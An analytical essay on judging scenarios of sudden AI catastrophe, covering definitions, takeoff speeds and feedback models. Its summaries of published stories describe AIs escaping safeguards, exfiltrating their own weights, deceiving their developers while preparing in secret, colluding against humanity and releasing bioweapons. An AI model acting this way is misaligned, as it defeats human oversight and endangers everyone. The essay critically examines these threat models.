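# Would a superintelligence bring sudden collapse? How to judge scenarios of abrupt and gradual AI catastrophe

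## The claim and the words needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) might one day cause a disaster that ends human civilization. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces this worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity, through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2002, Bostrom warned that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligent machine goals that lead it to annihilate them. Writers have since described many routes to such a disaster, over periods ranging from days to decades.

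In the sudden version of AI catastrophe, a superintelligence appears that nobody can resist, and soon afterwards a previously stable world falls into a collapse like a nuclear winter.

Almost every word in the claim can have more than one meaning. "Soon" might mean an afternoon or five years, and "collapse" might mean a terrible decade or the death of everyone. Two people can agree with the claim and still expect quite different futures, so the words need clear definitions before the evidence can be judged.

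### What "like a nuclear winter" means

Nuclear winter is the cold and dark that would follow a large nuclear war if soot from burning cities rose high into the atmosphere and blocked the sun. Crops would fail over much of the world, and people would starve even in countries that had not been bombed. Taken literally, the phrase refers to these effects, which an AI might cause by starting a nuclear war or in some other way.

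In the Wall Street Journal's *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* (2025), the environmental writer Mark Lynas compares the speed of nuclear winter with that of climate change. He argues that climate change unfolds over decades and centuries, which gives people time to adapt their farming, while a nuclear winter would destroy civilization beyond repair "within months or years". That is fast, but much slower than the war that would cause it. The science has not established that the damage would be beyond repair, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) was still asking specialists whether a limited nuclear exchange could stay below the threshold for a nuclear winter.

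The phrase is also used as an analogy, with the opposite implication. In February 2024, the security experts Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack published *Today's AI Threat: More like Nuclear Winter than Nuclear War* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They were responding to a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and developers the previous May, that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack object to the comparison with nuclear war because it makes AI look like a single all-or-nothing blow. They prefer to think of AI as a disturbance to global systems, whose effects, like those of a nuclear winter, would spread from one system to the next in ways that are hard to foresee.

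They give three reasons. First, the war comparison dates from the early Cold War and leaves out what people later learned about nuclear danger. Second, all-or-nothing thinking led to some of the most dangerous turns of the nuclear arms race, and could do the same again. Third, present-day AI, which they consider far from superintelligent, already causes chains of disruption: disinformation breeds distrust, social media algorithms increase polarization, and mass-produced synthetic media weaken people's shared sense of what is real.

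Only the last of these reasons is about how AI behaves in the world. It supports expecting harm by many small routes, but it does not rule out a sudden blow, since a society could suffer both. The point about the arms race concerns what happens when governments believe in a sudden blow. That is a reason to handle the belief with care, but it is not evidence that the belief is false. The image of a nuclear winter is also less gradual than the argument requires, because a real one would start with a distinct event, a war, and the slow cascade would follow.

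Still, a reader who sees "AI" and "nuclear winter" together has to check whether the writer supports or disputes the idea of a sudden collapse. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack use the image to dispute it, so quoting them in support of an overnight collapse would reverse their argument.

### Superintelligence and the power to prevail

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that came before the book of the same name, defines a superintelligence as a general intelligence far ahead of the best human minds in every area of thought that matters. In common use the bar is slightly lower, and a system only has to outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both definitions require breadth, so chess programs don't qualify even though they have beaten every human player for years. Bostrom's idea of intelligence also includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom, so a superintelligence would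 be better at persuading people than any politician, as well as better at physics than any physicist.

That definition covers ability but leaves open what the ability would let its owner do. A very clever machine on an isolated computer with nobody to talk to might do little. The literature has a separate term for power, *decisive strategic advantage*, which comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. In KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group that Katja Grace ran on the book, a participant summarized it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. "Nobody can resist" should mean exactly this. The advantage is relative, so the holder need not be indestructible, only far enough ahead to defeat everyone who would actually oppose it, even if they combined.

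Even with hindsight, people disagree about who has had such a lead. One member of Grace's group proposed the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men overcame states of millions. Others replied that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards and that European diseases had contributed greatly to the conquest. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered years later that an AI could find human allies too. The same member also proposed the United States in 1945, which might have used its first atomic bombs to dominate the world. Another member replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a huge part of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the United States could have done it, a small group inside the country would have found it hard. Since historical cases are this hard to settle, it is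 fair to ask anyone who forecasts an "invincible" machine whom it would be ahead of, by how much, and in what.

The holder of a decisive advantage might be a government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that a state that gained such an advantage through superintelligence could replace the present anarchy among states, where no authority stands above them, with a hierarchy. The paper treats the loss of human control over AI as a separate risk. The distinction matters for the claim of sudden collapse because a government with overwhelming power would normally want a working world to rule.

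An AI with the same power might not cause a collapse. In Grace's group, one participant imagined a dominant AI whose goals were to let human development continue and to prevent existential catastrophes. The United States did not try to dominate the world in 1945, whether or not it could have. So even a good argument that a superintelligence would be unbeatable does not show that anything would collapse.

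### Three ways to lose everything

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh takes this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. Bostrom's definition is wider and covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so the fate of humanity's successors can also count.

Ord also takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that add up to something bad. Anyone who adopts that wording rules out slow ruin before looking at the evidence. Kasirzadeh avoids this by separating *decisive* risk, which comes from one abrupt event, from *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a trigger brings it down. It seems better to define catastrophe by its outcome alone and use evidence to judge how quickly it would happen.

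*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. *Extinction* means that no living member of the species remains, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. *Irreversible collapse* means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilization. *Permanent disempowerment* means that people lose all meaningful influence over civilization's direction and every realistic way to regain it. This could happen without a prior disaster, and while people are numerous and comfortable.

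Evidence for one of these outcomes does not establish the others. Suppose somebody shows convincingly that an AI could shut down the electricity supply of every large country for a year. The damage would be appalling, but to show that it would lead to irreversible collapse, they must also explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Showing that recovery would be slow is not enough, because a society that has not recovered after fifty years may recover after eighty. To show that the shutdown would lead to extinction, they must explain how the harm would reach people all over the planet who depend little on electricity. Disempowerment requires different evidence, about institutions and who can still overrule them.

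Sienicki and Sienicki put the gap between disaster and permanent loss into a formula. Write *p* for the probability that AI brings about a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and *Q* for the probability that humanity, once in that catastrophe, avoids all three endpoints. Then:

probability of an existential outcome by way of catastrophe = *p* × (1 − *Q*)

With invented figures, if *p* were 10 percent and *Q* were 90 percent, the formula would give 1 percent. Someone who considered only *p* could estimate it correctly and still overstate the existential risk tenfold. The formula deliberately excludes permanent disempowerment that happens without an earlier catastrophe. The probability of that path has to be added separately, and a person who studies only sudden disasters will tend to set it at zero without noticing.

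The sudden claim is worded in terms of collapse, so collapse is its natural endpoint. Whether the collapse would be irreversible is a separate question. A literal nuclear winter ends when the soot falls out of the sky, but whether civilization then recovers depends on who and what is left.

### Hours, months or decades

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. CeSIA's textbook chapter *1.6 Takeoff* distinguishes the speed of takeoff from AI *timelines*, which concern when advanced AI will arrive. A person can expect a long wait for advanced AI and then a very fast takeoff, or a short wait and then a slow one.

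Fast takeoff is famous largely because of a mechanism described in Bostrom's 2009 essay. A "seed AI" that can modify itself uses its intelligence to make a smarter version, which does the same. Each cycle runs faster than the one before, and radical superintelligence follows within weeks or even hours. Bostrom called this a hypothesis and allowed that the transition might instead be gradual, with several powers sharing it. Bostrom's 2014 book defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days, a moderate one as months to years, and a slow one as decades to centuries. By that scale, a takeoff of eighteen months is only moderate, though most governments would experience it as sudden.

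In *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then spending a year at OpenAI, drew a contrast that many people still have in mind. He described two camps of people who worried about AI and named them after branches of Judaism. The "Orthodox" camp, around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, worried most about "FOOM", in which an AI that looks innocuous turns, within hours or days, to plotting to kill all humans. The "Reform" camp, which included Aaronson, worried most about a "slow-moving trainwreck", in which well-informed people see the danger decades ahead, as with climate change, but cannot align everyone's incentives to prevent it.

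Kokotajlo replied in the comments that this misdescribed the first camp, since Yudkowsky had often spoken of much longer periods, such as six months. Kokotajlo's own estimate had been a few months to a few years, though he had recently moved toward a faster takeoff. Aaronson, who placed himself firmly outside FOOM, answered that he remembered Yudkowsky writing of hours or days in earlier years. He proposed counting a year or less as FOOM, a decade or more as not FOOM, and anything in between as indeterminate.

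Both memories have some basis. In an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a jump over weeks or hours. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the argument, reports his view as anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. Counting from when AI first does useful research gives a longer takeoff than counting from the last breakthrough, even for the same events.

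So the gap between the camps is smaller than in Aaronson's first version, but it remains, because six months and thirty years pose different problems. Speed matters so much to the first camp because, as a commenter on Aaronson's post explained, a quick catastrophe leaves no chance to learn by trial and error, so the first powerful system has to be right. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records the more hopeful argument that without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe, debate and respond. Aaronson's trainwreck is a reason not to rely too heavily on that hope, since its passengers have plenty of time and still crash.

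Aaronson and Kokotajlo were also not quite timing the same thing. Aaronson's "hours or days" was how long an AI would take to go from seeming harmless to plotting murder, while Kokotajlo's months and years measured the growth of ability. Lynas's months or years, for a real nuclear winter, measured the damage after the attack. One of these periods can be short while another is long. AI could take three years to grow from human level to superintelligence, in full public view, and the collapse could still take only a week. That growth could also happen within a week inside one company's computers, with no visible change in the streets outside for years.

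## Write the sudden scenario out step by step

A forecast of sudden collapse is usually a single story in which an AI becomes more capable, turns against people and causes damage. To judge that story, a reader has to break it into testable claims.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) divides each risk into three parts common in safety engineering: a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event, and a consequence. For a biological attack, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For a sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is its creation of bioweapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin writes that arguments for the sudden version typically present catastrophe as the default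 result of building a superintelligence and leave out how it would physically happen.

Three headings can show where a scenario has gaps, but filling them takes more steps. If a scenario goes from a superintelligent AI to a fleet of drones, the writer has to explain how the AI got its factories and why it wanted drones. Sienicki and Sienicki use a longer chain, which includes the spread of the harm, the failure to stop it and the failure to recover, and they ask for a separate argument for each step. The published scenarios include some of these arguments and omit others.

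### Four published scenarios

*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with a self-improving AI like Bostrom's seed AI. It argues that the self-improvement would either die out quickly or run away, because only a finely balanced rate of diminishing returns would keep the growth slow enough for people to follow. It also describes an AI that might be improving so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, and the extra computing power sets off rapid growth, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction.

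Yudkowsky gave no timetable and doubted that mathematics could supply one. A commenter named Phil objected that, without numbers, Yudkowsky could not say that the process might take a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that even if one cannot predict an asteroid's path, one can estimate how small a target it has to hit. The essay ends when the AI is far smarter than people, and it describes no deaths.

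Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes how an AI could kill everyone. The AI has internet access and uses online services and an unwitting human helper to make microscopic machines that copy themselves. The machines spread around the world, hide in people's bodies and act on a timer. Yudkowsky writes that losing to such an AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling dead "within the same second". He calls this scenario a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and might find something better.

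Bostrom's 2014 book divides its takeover story into four phases. First, researchers build an AI that still depends on their help. Second, the AI becomes better than they are at designing AI, and improves itself. Third, it prepares in secret while pretending to be cooperative. Fourth, it acts openly once it is too strong to need secrecy. This last phase may begin with a strike that kills all humans, using a weapon that the AI has already spread around the world and sets off everywhere at once. Bostrom adds that the AI might not strike at all, and that people could die because its construction projects covered the planet, perhaps within days or weeks.

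Three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, follow a fictional AI called Sable. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In Kraus's retelling in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Sable gets past its safeguards, steals the numbers that make up its own model and runs a copy where nobody is watching. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a plague that lasts for years. It then improves itself into a true superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. In a blog post about a draft of the book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson reports that the self-copying machines consume the planet's surface in hours or days. He writes that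 at this point in the story, a large part of him still suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares have overlooked practical bottlenecks.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact dates. It has two endings, and in the "race" ending almost everyone dies. By March 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI that can do the work of the best human programmers in AI research. By September, its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. Researchers find signs of this, but a committee votes six to four to keep using it. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4, and Agent-5 reaches superintelligence in December. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the government and then manages a vast programme to build robots and weapons.

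China has a rival AI with hostile aims. In 2029 the two AIs make a deal against humanity's interests and design a joint replacement, Consensus-1, which both governments welcome as a peace treaty. By mid-2030 people are in the way of Consensus-1's expansion, so it releases biological weapons that infect almost everyone unnoticed, and then triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

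### Five steps and how long they take

For all their differences, these stories depend on the same five steps:

1. Ability grows. AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.
2. Ability becomes unbeatable power. The AI, or whoever controls it, gains a decisive strategic advantage, which takes computers, factories, money, weapons or trusted positions as well as intelligence.
3. Someone starts the destruction. The holder of that power has a reason to use it destructively, and to do so at that time.
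4. The damage spreads. The harm reaches most of the world before people can contain it.
5. Recovery fails. The survivors, if there are any, never rebuild.

For each step, a reader can write down who acts, what they need, how long it takes and what observation would count against it. The fourth step, for example, includes the claim in *AI 2027* that most people die within hours. For that to happen, the weapons must reach nearly everyone, no hospital or laboratory can notice them during the silent period, and the trigger must work everywhere at about the same time. A biologist can assess each of these requirements without having an opinion about superintelligence.

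Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has begun to do so in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that death by bioweapon is far less certain than the story makes it seem. The scenario assumes technology far ahead of today's, and he points out that the defenders should have that technology too.

The table shows how long each story allows for each step.

| Step | Yudkowsky, *Hard Takeoff* and *AGI Ruin* | Bostrom's 2014 book | Yudkowsky and Soares | *AI 2027*, race ending |
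|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability grows | No figure; either very slow or too fast to follow | No figure in the story itself | No figure; Sable becomes fully superintelligent only after starting the plague | Nine months, March to December 2027 |
| Ability becomes unbeatable power | No figure | Secret preparation, no figure | No figure; the plague comes first | About two years, to late 2029 |
| Someone starts the destruction | On a timer, no figure for the wait | When secrecy is no longer needed | Early, while Sable is still gaining power | About six months later, in mid-2030 |
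| The damage spreads | One second | All at once, or days to weeks if construction does the killing | Years for the plague, hours or days for the final machines | Hours for most people, after a silent spread of unstated length |
| Recovery fails | Nobody is left | Nobody is left | Nobody is left | Drones kill the survivors, no figure |

Nearly all the very short times are in the fourth row. The catastrophe in these stories is sudden for its victims, but its causes begin months or years earlier. In *AI 2027*, people die within hours, but the attack comes more than three years after the first superhuman programmer, and an AI is working against its makers for most of that time. In Bostrom's scenario, the strike is instantaneous because the AI has prepared for it in secret.

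The scenarios differ in how much of the preparation is hidden. Bostrom's AI conceals both its plans and its weapon. In *AI 2027*, the robots, factories and drones are visible, and everybody knows by late 2029 that the machines could overpower them. A whistleblower told the newspapers about Agent-4 two years earlier. Only the AI's intentions remain secret, and people trust it more with each week that passes without trouble. The two stories therefore call for different precautions. Better detection might defeat Bostrom's AI, but the people in *AI 2027* already have most of the facts and fail to act on them.

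In the same story, the decisive moment comes long before the deaths. The narrator judges that December 2027, about two and a half years before the attack, was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. By 2028 humanity is already permanently disempowered, but the economy is booming and people looking around would not think a collapse was under way.

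The steps need not happen in order. In Sable's story, the plague belongs to the fourth step but begins before Sable is a full superintelligence. All the claims in the list must still hold, but an AI might attack people before it has become unbeatable.

Even the exact figures are less certain than they look. *AI 2027* has AI progress within 2027 from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing everybody at everything, but says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. That one year could therefore be about ten weeks or five years. A story cannot settle how fast ability could grow, which is a question for takeoff models.

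The last row is the emptiest because all four scenarios end with nobody alive, so they don't address recovery. They offer almost no evidence that recovery would fail after a collapse that left many survivors, as a nuclear winter would.

### Predicting the defeat without predicting the moves

People who defend a scenario with missing steps often compare it to chess. A beginner playing the world champion can predict who will win without being able to predict the champion's moves. If a superintelligence were as far ahead of humanity as the champion is of the beginner, people could foresee their defeat without knowing how it would happen, so the scenario would not need to give the exact method.

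MIRI's *The Problem* makes a related argument about the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan when someone puts an obstacle in the way and keeps trying to win. *AI 2027* likewise compares guessing a superhuman AI's strategy with guessing the moves of a much better player. It still describes a specific strategy, arguing that the project would lose much of its value if it merely asserted that the AI would find a way.

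The comparison is right about one thing, which is that a person can be sure of an outcome and ignorant of the route. But in chess the certainty comes from a long record of results. Players have ratings based on their past games, and if one player's rating is higher than another's by *D* points, the standard formula gives the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

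expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

A player who is 400 rating points behind can expect about 0.09 points per game, and one who is 800 behind about 0.01. These predictions are reliable because people have played enormous numbers of rated games under the same rules. Humanity has no such record against a superintelligence, so nobody can estimate the odds this way.

A critic can go further and say that chess is the wrong model. Its rules never change, both players see the whole board, and each starts with the same sixteen pieces. In a real conflict, humanity would start with control of the armies, the power stations and the switches on the AI's own computers. Skill can make up for some disadvantage in material. In 2007 the chess program Rybka started each of eight games a pawn down against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest and still won the match. But no player, however strong, can win with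 only a king.

The counterargument is that a world without fixed rules should favour the cleverer side even more. Yudkowsky and Soares, whom Kraus quotes, compare the conflict to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". The cavalry would lose to weapons it did not know were possible. A superintelligence could also gather resources before anyone else knew there was a conflict, as Agent-5 does when the government puts it in charge of factories and weapons.

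With this answer the conclusion can stand, but the scenario again needs detail. A modern army beats cavalry because of equipment that took generations of research and industry to produce, and thinking harder on the day of battle would not have produced it. If the AI has to gather its material first, anyone proposing the scenario must explain how long that takes, who might notice and what they could do about it.

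An open world also gives people more options. Kraus suggests that billions of other capable AI agents could exist by the time a full superintelligence appears, and that some might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. The chess comparison can't help us decide between these views, because chess has only two players.

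At most, the chess comparison supports the second step, in which ability becomes unbeatable power. It cannot show that a superintelligence would want to destroy anyone, because chess players have already agreed to play against each other. It also cannot show how quickly a superintelligence would win, since a beginner is sure to lose to a champion but the game may last fifteen moves or sixty.

### Common errors in reading scenarios

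Unstated steps are easiest to miss when the story is well told. Kraus lists several things that have to go right for Sable. The company that built it does no real safety testing, and hundreds of businesses adopt it just as uncritically. Intelligence agencies notice its cyberattacks but blame human hackers. A plague goes on for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus considers these assumptions unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable. An author can defend each assumption, but only after someone has noticed it.

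The gap between competitors is another such assumption. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals start three to nine months behind. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, gives OpenBrain two American competitors only one month behind, because by early 2026 several companies seemed to be contending for the lead. The second step starts very differently with three AIs of similar strength than with a single AI that has no near equal.

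A striking achievement can also make it easy to overlook the steps that should follow it. When Sable finishes its training, it can prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Kraus in December 2025 called arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. An AI that can do this is far along in the first step, but its proof is not evidence that it can obtain laboratories in secret, or that it would start a plague if it could.

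Another error is to mistake vivid detail for likelihood. A story with dates, names and a committee vote feels more probable than a bare statement that AI might take over, but each added detail is one more thing that may turn out false. In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Robin Hanson similarly complained that people were neglecting other scenarios "because this one looks so sexy". He thought sudden takeover was possible, but compared it to a film plot in which an evil genius in a basement invents something that can conquer the world. Readers also add details of their own. *Hard Takeoff* gives no timetable, but Hanson later summarized Yudkowsky's scenario as a takeover that might need only a weekend. *Foom & Doom 1*, a more recent account of such scenarios, gives days, weeks or perhaps months.

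The date in the title of *AI 2027* misled people in the same way. When the scenario came out, its authors thought human-level general AI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035. In November 2025 they added a note at the top to prevent misunderstandings.

Detail is still useful. *AI 2027* reports that writing a concrete story led to far more specificity than is usual in discussions of the subject. A sensible way to use such a story is to identify the steps from its details, then estimate the chance of a broader outcome. The chance that an AI attacks in mid-2030 with a dozen biological weapons is tiny, but what matters is the chance that an AI with overwhelming power attacks at some point, by some means, which could be much larger.

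Critics make the opposite mistake when they refute one method and believe they have refuted all of them. Suppose a chemist proved that the microscopic machines in *AGI Ruin* could never work. Yudkowsky would lose his lower bound and his reason for thinking that everyone could die in the same second. He would not lose the whole argument, because *AI 2027* reaches a similar end by a different method. Sienicki and Sienicki state the general rule that blocking an essential link lowers the risk from that route, but we still have to examine the alternatives separately.

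Still, if a defender answers every refutation by saying the AI would think of something else, no evidence could disprove the claim. The most useful objections apply to every method. Any weapon has to be made somewhere and reach its victims, and both take time. If someone could show that these stages must last for months and would be hard to hide, all four scenarios would be weaker.

The last common error is to show that an AI could kill a billion people and then discuss extinction as if that had been shown too. Extinction needs its own argument. *AI 2027* at least attempts one by describing drones that hunt the people in bunkers and submarines. *AGI Ruin* leaves no room for a middle outcome. "If there are any survivors," Yudkowsky writes, "you solved alignment", meaning the problem of giving an AI safe goals. Readers who doubt this need separate estimates for a disaster that kills many people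 and one that kills everybody.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of thinking they have refuted the sudden scenario by showing that some people would survive an attack. The scenario is one of collapse, and a world with a billion hungry survivors and no working governments would fit it.

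## Estimate how fast AI ability could grow

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good published the argument behind most fast-takeoff scenarios. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

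Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute the word "unquestionably". Each improvement makes the machine a better researcher, but it also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. If ideas get harder faster than the machine gets better, progress slows, even with no people involved. So fully automating AI research does not guarantee an explosion. Whether one happens depends on the strength of the feedback, which has to be measured.

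### One machine or the whole economy

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether growth in AI ability would be concentrated in one project or spread out. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to find improvements to its own design and leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected growth to be spread out, because most progress in history has come from many small innovations that people copy, sell and combine. A project that kept its discoveries to itself would also lose access to everyone else's.

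Hanson looked at earlier jumps in the growth rate, when people took up farming and later industry, and thought another similar jump might produce an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. That would feel explosive to people living through it, but if thousands of firms grew together, none of them would automatically be able to defeat the rest.

People still argue about this. *Why They Disagree* compares the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast, and finds that the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do now but disagree about how soon more capable AI will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Much like Hanson, LeCun assumes that breakthroughs spread through the industry so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive lead.

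### How fast a "slow" takeoff can be

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, proposed a test in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19 percent a year, which no large economy has kept up for that long. Suppose the world managed it, and the next two doublings took two years and one year. Output would be eight times as large after seven years. By Christiano's test, this would be a slow takeoff even if the doubling time kept halving, so that the next doubling took six months and all the rest fit into the six months after that.

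Christiano expected slow takeoff because somebody will normally build a slightly worse version of any powerful technology first, and people will use it. Before there is an AI that could transform the economy in a month, there should be one that could transform it in a few years. On the slow view, AI therefore causes *more* disruption in the early years than on the fast view, where it has fairly little effect until shortly before the end.

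The test is useful because it does not require people to agree on a measure of intelligence. But output can lag far behind ability, because building permits, medical licences and old habits all delay the use of a new technology. The test's result could therefore come too late to help.

### The feedback calculation

A small model shows what the speed depends on. Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of computers. Let *K* be all the research done so far. The model has two assumptions:

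*S* = *K*^*r*

research done per month is proportional to *S*

Under the second assumption, AI does the research, so software that is twice as good does twice as much research. The number *r* is how many times software quality doubles each time total research doubles.

To double *S*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before, but the AI now works twice as fast. Dividing one by the other gives:

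length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | about 510 years |
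| 0.8 | 7.1 months | about 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | about 3 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | about 20 months |

With *r* at 2, the first doubling takes six months and all later doublings together take another 14.5, so the software level becomes infinite after about 20.5 months. No real system can do that, so growth would speed up until it reached some limit that the model leaves out. That limit would determine how far the explosion went.

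In the middle rows, the length of the second doubling differs by less than two months between an *r* of 0.8 and one of 1.2, but the time for ten doublings differs by about nine years. A forecaster with noisy early data could easily fail to tell which value of *r* applied.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that *r* is probably high enough for the feedback to overcome diminishing returns. On that view, the first AI systems able to do all AI research could lead to far more advanced ones within months, without new computers.

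Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious. Their general model has two feedback loops. Existing software makes new software easier or harder to find, and better software makes AI a better researcher. Acceleration sustains itself if the two loops together mean that a 1 percent rise in the software level raises the pace of discovery by more than 1 percent. (In the small model above, the pace rises by 2 − 1/*r* percent, which is more than 1 percent exactly when *r* is greater than 1.) In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the first loop alone falls well short of that threshold, and steady progress has needed ever more researchers.

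They then tried to measure the feedback in AI using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many AI tests. They estimated that acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Based on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. So in September 2026 the feedback was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. This calculation was rough, and newer evidence arrived within two months.

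### Would the computers run out?

In the small model, AI researchers need only time to think. In practice, they also need enormous amounts of computing power, or *compute*, to test their ideas. If software improves a hundredfold while the number of computers stays the same, a company has a hundred times the research labour but may have no compute left for experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is above 1, more thinking can largely make up for fewer experiments, for example because researchers choose them better. When it is below 1, adding more of one input soon stops helping unless the other also grows.

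Suppose a company weighs labour and compute equally, and gets a hundred times as much labour with the same compute. In the standard formula, research effort grows about 30 times if σ is 2, and 10 times if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it slightly less than doubles, and even infinite labour would only double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If researchers and compute are good substitutes, a company should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff numbers and compute prices from 2014 to 2024 to see whether the companies had done this.

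Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on what they counted. When they counted raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, so labour and compute are easy substitutes and an explosion is possible. But the largest models keep growing, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as they are. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-size experiments instead, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is worthless without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They would have to get so much easier that human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

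The results differ because compute has become cheaper while frontier experiments have become more expensive. The data cannot show whether researchers need frontier experiments or just compute. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true share changed a lot over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, the second one badly.

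Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes and replies to the general case for a bottleneck made by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch points out that inputs in other parts of the economy often depend on each other in this way, and that nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

One problem for the strict version is that the formula also limits the benefit of compute. With σ at 0.5, a fixed number of researchers could never more than double their progress by getting more compute. A researcher in 2012 who believed this would have expected today's data centres to be of little use without a vastly larger staff. σ may vary with scale. Whitfill has suggested that it might start above 1 and fall, in which case AI would improve explosively for a while and then slow down. The danger would depend on what AI could do by then.

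Other shortages could have the same effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many tasks that all have to be done, some of them only by people. Making AI cheaper to run does not remove those tasks, so the human share of the work has to shrink as well. Training time is another constraint, because a new generation of models can take months to train. The tenth doubling, in the table's last row, takes about eight days, which would be possible only if most improvements did not require training a new model or if training became much faster.

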